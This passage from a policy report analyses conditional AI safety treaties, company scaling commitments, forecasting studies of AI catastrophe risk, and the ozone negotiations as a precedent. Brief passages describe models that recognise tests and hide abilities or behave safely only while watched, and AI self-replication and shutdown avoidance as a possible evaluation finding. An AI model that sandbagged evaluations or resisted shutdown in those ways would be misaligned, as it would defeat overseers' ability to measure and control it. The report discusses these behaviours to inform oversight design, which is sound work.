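A more sensitive trigger gives earlier warning but goes off more often. Suppose a stricter test always gives warning in time, but the worried state puts the chance of failing it at 90% and the sceptical state at 30%. The worried state gains 0.90, while the sceptical state loses 0.12 and needs a small payment. Together, the two states still do better than they would with the original test if half of all catastrophes came before that test's result.

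### If-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea of if-then commitments in 2023 and described them in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. They take the form "if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place", and the developer delays deployment or development if the safeguards aren't ready.

In Karnofsky's main example, the commitment takes effect when a model can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer may then deploy the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). A developer that can't meet these conditions is not allowed even to keep the model.

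Karnofsky presents this as a compromise between people who expect the capability very soon and people who expect it much later or never. People who expect it soon think the commitment will bring important safeguards, while the others think it will require little more than running tests. The compromise uses disagreement in the same way as the table, but it concerns misuse and requires a halt only when safeguards are missing.

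In the ideal test, reasonably talented people without expertise would try to make a weapon with the model's help, while a control group tried with only textbooks and search engines. Nobody can safely run that experiment, but researchers can instead use a harmless pathogen that presents similar difficulties, or have a human expert play the part of a future model to find out which steps are hardest. In 2024, most tests were much simpler, such as asking a model questions about biology. Although a poor score on an easy test suggests that the model is safe, a good score doesn't prove that it is dangerous. Karnofsky therefore proposes a buffer, so that the safeguards become compulsory when tests suggest that the model is close to having the dangerous capability.

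### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a similar arrangement between states, which would have to include the United States and China. Government AI safety institutes would set a limit on training compute and revise it as needed. Developers could exceed it only under supervision, with the institutes or other public bodies periodically examining each model's inner workings during development. Accredited private firms could audit the developers' security and risk management. If the institutes found that a model posed an unacceptable risk from loss of control, another malfunction or misuse, the member states would have to make sure its development paused.

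The proposal does not settle what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. It requires the institutes to be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but it requires a pause only when they determine that the model does. Negotiators would have to decide whether the developer must stop until it proves the model safe, as a worried state might insist, or may continue until somebody proves it dangerous, as a sceptical state might.

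The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review set compute thresholds between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵ FLOP to identify models with systemic risk, and President Biden's 2023 executive order required reports on models above 10²⁶. Compute is easier to verify than capability, because inspectors can track chips and monitor data centres. But both states already expect very large training runs, so if a pause began at the next one, the sceptical state would lose almost the full 1. Scholefield and colleagues avoid this by using compute only to select models for testing. The audits then determine whether development pauses, and the states can disagree about them.

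### Amodei's waiting period and blocking power

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines American legislation with compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside the companies. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes Amodei's proposal that a company that builds a significantly more capable model should have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve future models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. The government could also block a model's release, or its training and use inside the company, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) had asked for government power to block deployment.

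The waiting period applies whether or not anyone finds a danger, so companies have less to dispute, though they could still argue over whether a model is significantly more capable. Disagreement about risk does little to help the parties agree to it, because everybody expects better models and so expects the waiting period to take effect. Its advantage for a sceptic is that it delays AI development less than a pause would. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, estimates that applying it to every improvement from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months.

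The blocking power is closer to a trigger, but the proposal doesn't specify the evidence that would justify using it. Amodei also rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is only months, so such a long slowdown would probably require an international agreement.

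### Restricting first and relaxing later

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP at once, rather than waiting for evidence of danger. The ban would last until developers can build superintelligence safely, which might take decades. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, and they think a limit that is too high would be far worse than one that is too low. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, trained with about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, already exceeds the limit. They also warn that waiting makes an agreement harder to verify, because AI hardware may spread and its supply chain may become less concentrated.

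A state should prefer an immediate pause to a trigger agreement when

q × D × m > c × (1 − f).

Here m is the share of catastrophes that come before the trigger, c is the cost of a pause, and f is the chance that the trigger starts a pause. The left side is the expected harm from late warnings, and the right side is the expected saving from not pausing unless the trigger goes off. If half of all catastrophes come before the trigger, the worried state compares a harm of 0.9 with a saving of 0.5 and prefers to restrict now. The sceptical state compares 0.09 with 0.91 and prefers the trigger, as it would even if it were sure that no warning would come in time.

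The cost of a pause also depends on how hard it would be to end. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks there is little risk that people would fail to restart AI development for an extremely long time. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, argues that a pause would break the momentum of investment and that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks that halting and then resuming from a worse position would be a blunder. If such concerns doubled the cost of a pause to 2 in the example, the saving would rise to 1.0 and the worried state would come to prefer the trigger.

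The default also determines who benefits from a deadlock. While the parties argue about the evidence, development continues under a trigger agreement, whereas the ban continues under MIRI's draft.

Disagreement can also help states accept a pause that ends when agreed evidence appears. Suppose a ten-year pause costs each state 0.1 a year but will end after two years if the systems pass a test. The sceptical state thinks a pass is likely, so it puts its expected cost at 0.28 instead of 1. It also expects to gain 0.18 from greater safety, so a payment of just over 0.10 would persuade it to sign. If a pass reliably meant that development was safe, the worried state would gain 1.12 before subtracting that payment. Both sides must accept the test in advance, because a sceptical state that thinks no result will satisfy its rival will count the cost of all ten years.

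### Disputes about whether the event occurred

A trigger is useful only if the parties recognise when it has been met. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* presented evidence that AI was speeding up AI development, while acknowledging that no system could yet design and build its own successor alone. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa looked at the same evidence, including the growing share of code written by AI, and saw no real cause for concern. If a treaty's restrictions had been set to begin "when AI substantially accelerates AI research", the parties could have disagreed in the same way about whether the restrictions were in force.

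Negotiators can reduce this problem by agreeing on the test and the judge in advance, as people do with a bet. The researcher Luca Righetti, whose work Scholefield and colleagues review, suggests starting with a result that would clearly persuade policymakers and working backwards to a practical test. One possible example is a randomised trial of whether a model helps non-experts make a biological weapon. But loss of control is much harder to test, because nobody can run a trial that lets a superintelligent system escape. The UK's AI institute has said that current evaluations can't certify a system as safe.

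Choosing the judge is also difficult. Scholefield and colleagues note that security rules may give an institute full access only to models from its own country. Each government might therefore have to accept its rival's verdict on the rival's own models. If the clause required the agreement of the sceptical state's institute, and that institute would acknowledge only half of the real failures, the worried state's gain would fall from 1.2 to 0.6, even if every failure came in time.

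### Tests that developers or models can distort

A developer that will have to stop after a bad result has a reason to test gently or to withhold the result. To counter this, Amodei proposes giving outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees. Responding to Amodei's earlier proposal in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objected to a comparison with bank supervision, because bank supervisors have influence only when backed by serious government penalties. The November proposal partly meets this objection by making access compulsory and letting the government block models. But if a sceptical state's government wants to avoid a pause, it may not punish a company for hiding evidence.

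Compulsory tests on a fixed schedule would make it harder to avoid looking for the agreed evidence. But if misbehaviour can stop development, companies will still be less willing to let their models attempt tasks in which they might misbehave, and outsiders will learn less about the models, as Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, instead propose that auditors check how companies use their computing power and that governments cap the share used to make AI more capable. They estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the rapid acceleration they expect by a year. A cap avoids disputes about capability tests, but a sceptical state would have to accept slower AI development whether or not any danger appeared.

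Models can also produce misleading test results. Karnofsky warns that a model may reveal an ability only with different prompts, further training or better tools, or may seem capable because it has memorised similar problems. Skilled testers with enough time can correct some of these errors. It is harder to correct for a model that recognises a test and behaves safely or hides an ability until the test ends. A buffer wouldn't catch this model, because it would seem too weak to enter the buffer. Testers can look for signs of concealment inside the model, but Scher and colleagues point out that nobody can say with certainty why an AI made a particular choice.

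### Keeping the promise after the trigger

The agreed evidence is likely to appear when AI is highly capable, which is also when a state may gain most from breaking a pause. Whether the sceptical state complies at that point depends on how much the evidence changes its mind about the risk.

In the example where the warning always comes in time, the sceptical state puts the chance of catastrophe at 2% and the chance of a failed test at 10%, so a failure should raise its q to 20%. That is above the 10% threshold in the two-state model, so the state has no reason to cheat if winning is still worth 1. If winning is now worth 3, the threshold rises to 25%. The state's q is then too low to deter cheating by itself, and inspectors need at least a 25% chance of catching violations in time. If the state instead considers the test irrelevant and leaves its q at 2%, the inspectors need a 94% chance.

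Negotiators should choose a trigger event that the sceptic would find persuasive, even if another event would alarm the worried state more. A sceptic may sign a clause triggered by an event it considers unlikely and meaningless, but it will have little reason to comply if the event happens.

The parties can also start inspections and chip tracking before the trigger goes off, so they don't have to build a verification system in an emergency. But the sceptical state's net gain from the clause is at most 0.08, so it will want compensation if it loses more than that from these preparations. Westover argues that slowing down now is more convincing than promising to stop later, and that a sudden trigger may leave too little time to coordinate.

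Once the agreed evidence appears, a sceptic can still object that the test measured the wrong thing. The sceptic may be right, since a model that answers biology questions well can't necessarily help someone build a weapon. The treaty could make the restrictions automatic and require a joint decision to lift them, with scheduled reviews like those in the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty. The sceptic would then gain less by changing what counts as dangerous, but a needless pause would last longer if the test was wrong, and the sceptic could still withdraw from the treaty.

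### What companies did with their own thresholds

AI companies have already tried setting triggers for themselves. OpenAI's early framework, as Karnofsky describes it, barred deployment of a model that still scored "high" for risk after safeguards, and barred further development of one that scored "critical". Google DeepMind named dangerous capability levels but decided case by case which safeguards each required. Anthropic's 2023 policy, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, required the company to pause training more powerful models if its safety procedures couldn't keep up.

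Some models came close enough to these thresholds for companies to act. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its third level of safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them. In July 2025, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology, though it lacked definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. Both companies acted on inconclusive evidence, which is encouraging for trigger agreements. But both added safeguards and released their products, so these cases don't show that a company would halt development when its own rules required it.

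Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) includes a safety roadmap, risk reports, external review and an appendix on commitments related to competitors. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive said that making commitments alone made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many close outside observers thought the company had broken its commitments. By July, the policy had reached version 3.4.

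Anthropic met at least one of its new goals early. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it had promised to develop, by January 2027, an internal method for bypassing its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as effectively as its outside testers' combined efforts. It reported reaching this goal in October 2026. The company judged its own success, and the goal didn't require it to slow development.

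In November 2026, Anthropic also took steps that did slow it down. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted this delay. Anthropic also adopted an experimental 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model to improve the capabilities of future models. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that it had paused general releases of new advanced models. These steps are evidence that a company will sometimes accept delays voluntarily, but not that it will obey a threshold it set years earlier. In Lifland's model, the six-week postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days,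 though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

Anthropic's withdrawal of its pause promise is good evidence that a trigger is easily abandoned when it binds only one competitor. It is weaker evidence about treaties, because a treaty would also bind rivals, which would weaken the executive's reason for abandoning the promise. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, describes countries as facing the same pressure not to slow down alone.

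States also differ from companies in ways that could make a treaty harder to keep. No authority can fine the United States or China or block their models, as a government can with a company. Anthropic's leaders openly fear catastrophe and still gave up their promise to pause. A sceptical government would fear it less, and might also expect to lose a decisive military advantage by keeping its promise.

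## Whether debate and evidence bring risk forecasts together

A trigger agreement depends on a sceptic taking the danger more seriously once the agreed evidence appears. This would be hard to test on governments, but when researchers brought together forecasters with opposed estimates and encouraged them to persuade one another, their estimates changed very little.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

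The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, who have a record of accurately predicting events up to two years away. They first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments.

The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so for distant questions they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other experts and superforecasters will say. They also offered prizes for good written arguments. A summary Hadshar wrote with the institute gives the final median estimates.

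| Outcome by 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction, or leaves fewer than 5,000 people | 3% | 0.38% |
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 12% | 2.13% |

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that experts and superforecasters didn't materially change each other's views in four months of discussion. The experts' estimate of the probability of extinction was still about eight times the superforecasters'. Aumann's theorem doesn't rule out such a disagreement, because it assumes common priors and the two groups may have started with different ones.

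Different expectations about when advanced AI will arrive explain only part of the gap. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the risk again, assuming that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1% and the experts' from 2% to 6%, so the experts' median was still six times as high.

Karger and colleagues think the participants probably looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, which is easier when nobody will soon find out who was right. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. They also overestimated how worried others were.

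In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, some participants blamed the format. They describe exchanging written notes with largely anonymous teammates, waiting more than a week for replies, and losing motivation. About 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The tournament is therefore good evidence that months of online argument can fail to change minds, but weaker evidence about what more intensive discussion might do.

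Participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts tended to give lower estimates of risk. This might favour the sceptics, but Hadshar points out that superforecasters did better mainly because they were good at predicting other superforecasters. Superforecasters are a fairly small group who often discuss forecasts with one another, so their advantage may have come from knowing their colleagues.

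The two groups agreed more about what to do. When asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce existential risks, both gave the largest share to AI. People with a low q can therefore still want more work on safety. But spending an extra $10,000 is much easier than giving up a lead in AI, and the survey didn't ask about a pause.

### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

In April and May 2023, the institute tried a smaller and more demanding format. It recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 who were sceptical, and asked them to find out why they disagreed. All of the concerned participants were experts in relevant fields, and nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. Over eight weeks of reading, online discussion and video calls, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31 hours.

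The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Existential catastrophe here meant extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover. The gap shrank by about five percentage points, but many participants said the arguments weren't why their estimates changed. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three attributed the change to the extra attention policymakers and the public were paying to AI risk after GPT-4's release.

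Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main reason they disagreed. They then looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would most change their estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100. Most of those answers were due by 2030.

One of the best questions was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI could, for example, copy itself independently and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would make the sceptics more worried, because they gave more weight to demonstrations than to theory. The concerned group would become less worried if years of progress passed without one. Apart from this question, the two groups mostly wanted different evidence. The concerned group's best questions were about progress in aligning AI with human intentions, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies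 and demonstrations of harmful power-seeking by AI. Each group also thought it would be highly informative to see whether its own peers changed their minds.

The METR question was expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of about 5%. The safety test in this report's earlier examples was far more decisive. In the version where a failed test always comes before a catastrophe, a pass would lower both states' estimates to zero, and a failure would raise the worried state's estimate to 33% and the sceptical state's to 20%. If real tests are more like the METR question, most of the disagreement will remain after the test in a trigger agreement.

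Small changes in a sceptic's estimate of catastrophe risk can still matter for a treaty. The institute describes a fairly informative question that would raise a sceptic's estimate from 1% to 3.37% if the answer was alarming, and lower it to 0.41% otherwise. In the two-state model, moving from 1% to 3.37% reduces the chance of detection needed to prevent cheating from 91% to 69%. The sceptic's estimate would still be far below a worried state's 25%, but the sceptic would be easier to hold to an agreement.

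### Which group was more accurate

By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were about equally accurate overall. The most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance.

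The experts forecast AI progress more accurately than the superforecasters did. Across four measures, they had given an average probability of 24.6% to what actually happened, compared with 9.7% for superforecasters. For example, AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which experts had given an 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3%. The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on some climate technology. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram, the superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50.

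Forecasting accuracy was almost uncorrelated with beliefs about existential risk, so neither side can use these results to show that its estimate of catastrophe risk is better. Correctly forecasting the result of a mathematics competition also doesn't require any view on whether people can control superintelligence.

More recent progress has again been faster than most forecasters expected. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution that its AI agents had found to one of these problems. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares several sets of forecasts with what happened and finds that superforecasters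 and the public underestimated progress most, while experts did somewhat better. A sceptical state whose doubts never depended on AI advancing slowly could accept all of this and keep its q at 2%.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in 2026

The institute also runs the panel, which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. It repeats some questions, so its results can show whether people change their minds as AI improves.

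*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) compares the same people's estimates, made nine months apart, of how important AI would be by 2040. Participants gave the later estimates in Wave 8, conducted in April and May 2026. They used a ten-point scale on which a 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and an 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between the groups fell by about half. Most participants (74%) stayed within one point of their first answer.

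On some questions, superforecasters now expect faster progress than experts do. Their median date for AI that can complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability was 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts. Fast progress seems to have narrowed the gap between the two groups' expectations about AI's abilities and importance. But this is not evidence that their estimates of catastrophe risk have converged, because AI could be important whether it is safe or dangerous.

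Wave 9, conducted in May and June 2026, included direct questions about catastrophe. The table gives the median expert's probability that AI will cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The figures for slow and rapid progress come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), and the overall estimates come from its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

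| Assumed AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The overall estimate for 2100 is less than half the 12% that the tournament's AI experts gave in 2022. The two groups were made up of different people, recruited in different ways, so the lower figure doesn't show that experts have become less worried.

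The table also suggests how much disagreement could come from different expectations about the speed of progress. If two governments accepted these medians, but one was certain that progress would be rapid and the other that it would be slow, they would put the risk by 2100 at 10% and 2% respectively. That gap is large, but smaller than the one between the worried state at 20% and the sceptical state at 2%. The rest of that wider gap would have to come from different beliefs about what advanced AI will do or how well people will respond.

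Experts and superforecasters disagree less about smaller disasters than about extinction. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. The public's median was 35%. Since experts and superforecasters already expect such an event, seeing one happen is unlikely to settle their disagreement about extinction.

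Median forecasts leave out a lot of variation. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the total variation in the panel's early forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Advanced AI models disagree too. When the institute asked four of them in September 2026 for the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050, their answers ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%, although they had probably been trained on much of the same public writing.

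### Why the same evidence can leave people apart

In this report's first example of Bayes' rule, ten independent warnings made both the worried and the sceptical state almost certain of catastrophe. Both states knew how strongly each warning pointed to catastrophe. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, study what happens when people are slightly unsure how to interpret such signals. In their model, two people with different priors watch the same endless series of signals. They eventually learn how often each signal appears, but may still disagree about what that frequency implies.

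Suppose two states put the probability that AI is dangerous at 30% and 1%, and then watch AI systems fail 70% of thousands of safety tests. Before the tests, both states thought a failure rate this high was 95% likely if AI was dangerous, and 5% likely if AI was safe and the tests were provoking harmless mistakes. Each state therefore multiplies its odds by 19, which moves the worried state to 89% and the sceptical state to 16%. More tests of the same kind won't bring their estimates together, because both states already know the failure rate and disagree only about its cause.

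The result can be worse if the states expected different failure rates. Suppose both expected safe systems to fail 10% of the tests, but the worried state expected dangerous systems to fail 70% and the sceptical state expected them to fail 90%. If the systems then fail 70%, the result matches what the worried state expected from dangerous systems. The sceptical state didn't expect that rate from either safe or dangerous systems, and thinks faulty tests are the more likely explanation.

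| | Worried state | Sceptical state |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability that AI is dangerous | 30% | 1% |
| Chance of a 70% failure rate if AI is dangerous | 99% | 0.2% |
| Chance of a 70% failure rate if AI is safe | 1% | 0.8% |
| Probability of danger after the tests | 98% | 0.25% |

The sceptical state has become less worried after seeing AI systems fail most of their tests. It would reach the same conclusion if both of its small probabilities were a thousand times smaller, because only their ratio matters. The main point of the paper by Acemoglu and colleagues is that, for this reason, some forms of doubt about what the signals mean leave people far apart for ever, however slight the doubt, even though each person had been nearly certain of learning the truth.

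Only some kinds of doubt have this effect. In one standard version of the model, disagreement lasts only if people give fairly substantial probabilities to results far from what they expect. If those probabilities fall quickly, as in a normal distribution, the disagreement disappears as the doubts shrink. Acemoglu and colleagues also show that two people's beliefs can stay close for a long time before separating. Two governments that agree after the first few tests may therefore disagree again after many more.

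Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of inspectors looking for a secret nuclear weapons programme. Radioactive residue at three sites would look like proof, but residue everywhere in the country would suggest faulty instruments. Similarly, if AI systems failed every safety test, including trivial ones, a sceptic might doubt the tests.

Forecasters draw opposite conclusions from the same kind of event. Some in Wave 9 expected warning events to lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. An early accident might partly reassure them, while a more pessimistic forecaster could treat it as a sign of worse to come. Similarly, some concerned participants in the adversarial collaboration lowered their estimates in response to GPT-4, a more capable model, because it made other people pay attention.

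People also choose different reference classes, the sets of past cases they use to judge a new one. Many sceptics in the collaboration reasoned that the world usually changes slowly, so a sudden extinction is unlikely. The concerned group started from cases in which a more intelligent species arrived, such as the extinction of many large mammals after humans spread across the continents. Another year without a catastrophe fits both views, since the concerned group expects disaster only once AI is much more capable than people. The groups also disagreed about how far to trust theoretical arguments with many steps.

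The two groups were much closer about the very long run. Both thought AI would probably be able to outperform people at most economically important mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group. The sceptics gave a 30% chance of a set of very bad outcomes from AI within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450. A sceptic with that timeline may accept that superintelligence is dangerous and still see no need for a treaty now.

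The podcast study by Koçak and colleagues also points to disagreement about how AI will behave. They separated basic disagreements from those that would disappear if a more basic one were resolved. In the debate about existential risk, 40% of the basic disagreements were about cause and effect, 26% were about forecasts, and only 19% were about current facts, although facts made up 39% of the premises. Pessimists most often argued that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals that left no place for humans. Optimists often replied that there was no credible path to superintelligence in the near term, or that AI would lack the drives that animals evolved.

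Koçak and colleagues suggest that research and critical tests can narrow disagreements about causes, and that accumulating evidence can resolve disagreements about forecasts. This is plausible when the parties agree in advance on what a result would mean. Acemoglu and colleagues' model shows why evidence alone may not be enough when the parties haven't agreed on this.

### From forecasters to governments

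None of these participants represented a state, and the organisers didn't choose them at random. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and concern that AI could cause human extinction is common in that movement. For the 2023 project, the institute chose 22 people because they disagreed strongly. Many of them had probably thought about the question for years, so a minister who has never considered it might be easier to persuade.

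A minister's estimate might also be less stable. When the tournament's organisers asked members of the public to give the probability of extinction as odds, such as one in a million, the answers were around a million times lower than when they asked for percentages. Superforecasters and experts are more used to small probabilities, and the organisers didn't test whether the wording affected them too. A government's stated q could depend partly on how its advisers phrased the question.

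The forecasters also had little to lose by being wrong. Most of the outcomes were decades away, and the forecasters' rewards depended partly on predicting one another's forecasts. Governments can use intelligence services, order tests and question company executives, which might help them resolve disagreements that outsiders can't. But they also answer to voters, companies and armed forces, and may have stronger reasons to protect a position they have already taken.

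The studies also don't show how large a risk a government would accept. One sceptic in the 2023 project wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance that 60% of humanity would die. But neither had to decide what their country should give up to reduce the risk.

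## What scientific assessments did in earlier treaty negotiations

Governments have had to make that choice before. In talks on the ozone layer, acid rain and climate change, they had access to shared scientific assessments, which are expert reviews of the evidence organised for governments. During the nuclear arms talks of the 1980s, scientists warned that a nuclear war could wreck the climate. In every case, some governments took the danger seriously and others doubted it.

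### How to tell whether an assessment mattered

An assessment can change a government's estimate of a danger, its negotiating position, both or neither. A government might believe a report but refuse to act because acting is too expensive, or doubt the report but sign the treaty because it would hurt competitors more.

A government's position may change after a report because of an election, an accident or a cheaper substitute in the same year, so comparing its position before and after is not enough to show the report's influence. It also helps to compare governments that read the same report but had different interests. If each went on defending whatever suited its own industries, the report probably changed little. If their positions converged, the report still may not be the reason, because governments often commission assessments when they are already inclined to act.

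Clark, Mitchell and Cash, in *Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments*, first defined influence as leading governments to adopt policies they wouldn't otherwise have adopted. They later included changes in beliefs, goals, institutions and the terms of debate, because effects can be slow and indirect. The wider definition captures more real influence, but it also makes it hard to conclude that any assessment had none. The US National Academies, which compared eight assessment processes, thought it virtually impossible to separate an assessment's effect from the economic and political pressures on decision makers.

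### Ozone before the Montreal Protocol

Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift into the stratosphere and release chlorine that destroys the ozone that blocks harmful ultraviolet light. More than a decade later, nobody had proved it. Benedick (2005), the chief American negotiator, recalls in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* that thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically meaningful loss of ozone over the middle latitudes.

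About 150 scientists from several countries then produced *Atmospheric Ozone 1985*, a three-volume study whose sponsors included NASA, UN agencies and the European Commission. In February 1986 a committee of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) reviewed the evidence. UNEP's *Executive Summary of the Assessment of Ozone Layer Modification* (1986) reported no significant trend in total ozone worldwide. Springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about 40% since 1957, but the committee didn't know why, or whether it could happen elsewhere. Models predicted an average ozone loss of 10% over 70 years if CFC production kept doubling every 25 years or so.

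The United States and the European Community (EC), the forerunner of the European Union, had helped to pay for the same science but drew different conclusions from it. In December 1986 the Americans proposed a freeze followed by cuts of up to 95%, according to UNEP's *Draft Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1986). In the European Community's discussion paper *Protection of the Ozone Layer* (1986), EC negotiators suggested only a limit on production, perhaps at 1986 levels, with any later steps to depend on further review. The European Commission's *Legal provisions of COM(1985)644* (1985) shows that a year earlier the Commission had put off re-examining its policy until the international assessment was ready, treating the assessment as both an authority and a reason to wait.

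Interests explain much of this gap. Benedick says the EC relied largely on data from a few chemical companies, and that the Americans once found an official EC instruction drafted on the letterhead of Atochem, a French producer. Benedick was bargaining against the EC, so his account isn't neutral. The Americans also had a reason to want a treaty whatever they thought of the chemistry. The State Department feared that without one, the courts would force the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to restrict American companies alone, according to the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024), a collection of declassified records.

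### What changed during 1987

After a negotiating session in February 1987, European and American delegates went home with quite different predictions of ozone loss. UNEP's director, Mostafa Tolba, worried that governments would use the dispute as an excuse for doing nothing. In April UNEP brought the main modellers together in Würzburg, West Germany, and had them apply their own models to the same nine scenarios. UNEP's *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1987) records that the results were very similar, and that the differences between models were mostly smaller than each model's margin of error. All of them could now support the forecast that a true worldwide freeze on the main CFCs would keep ozone loss below 2% by 2050.

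| Date | EC position | State of the shared evidence |
|---|---|---|
| December 1986 | An interim limit on production | Antarctic loss unexplained, no global trend |
| February 1987 | A freeze, and some reduction as a possible precaution | Forecasts differ between delegations |
| April 1987 | A freeze, then an automatic 20% cut | Modellers agree at Würzburg |
| September 1987 | Signs a treaty with a 50% cut | Antarctic loss still unexplained |
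| June 1990 | An end to CFCs by 1997, or at least before 2000 | CFCs identified as the cause |

Würzburg is good evidence that a shared exercise can bring experts' forecasts together, but weaker evidence that those forecasts moved the EC. An earlier UNEP report shows that the EC had already begun to shift in February. In April the EC's delegate defended the 20% cut as the strictest that most countries would accept, and didn't say the models showed it was needed. Other countries heard the same results and wanted different treaties. Switzerland proposed a 50% cut within five years. Japan, which complained that UNEP hadn't invited it to Würzburg, warned that many countries couldn't support strict measures. West Germany accepted that nobody had established a strict causal link between CFCs and harm to health, but wanted severe restrictions at once because proof would probably arrive too late.

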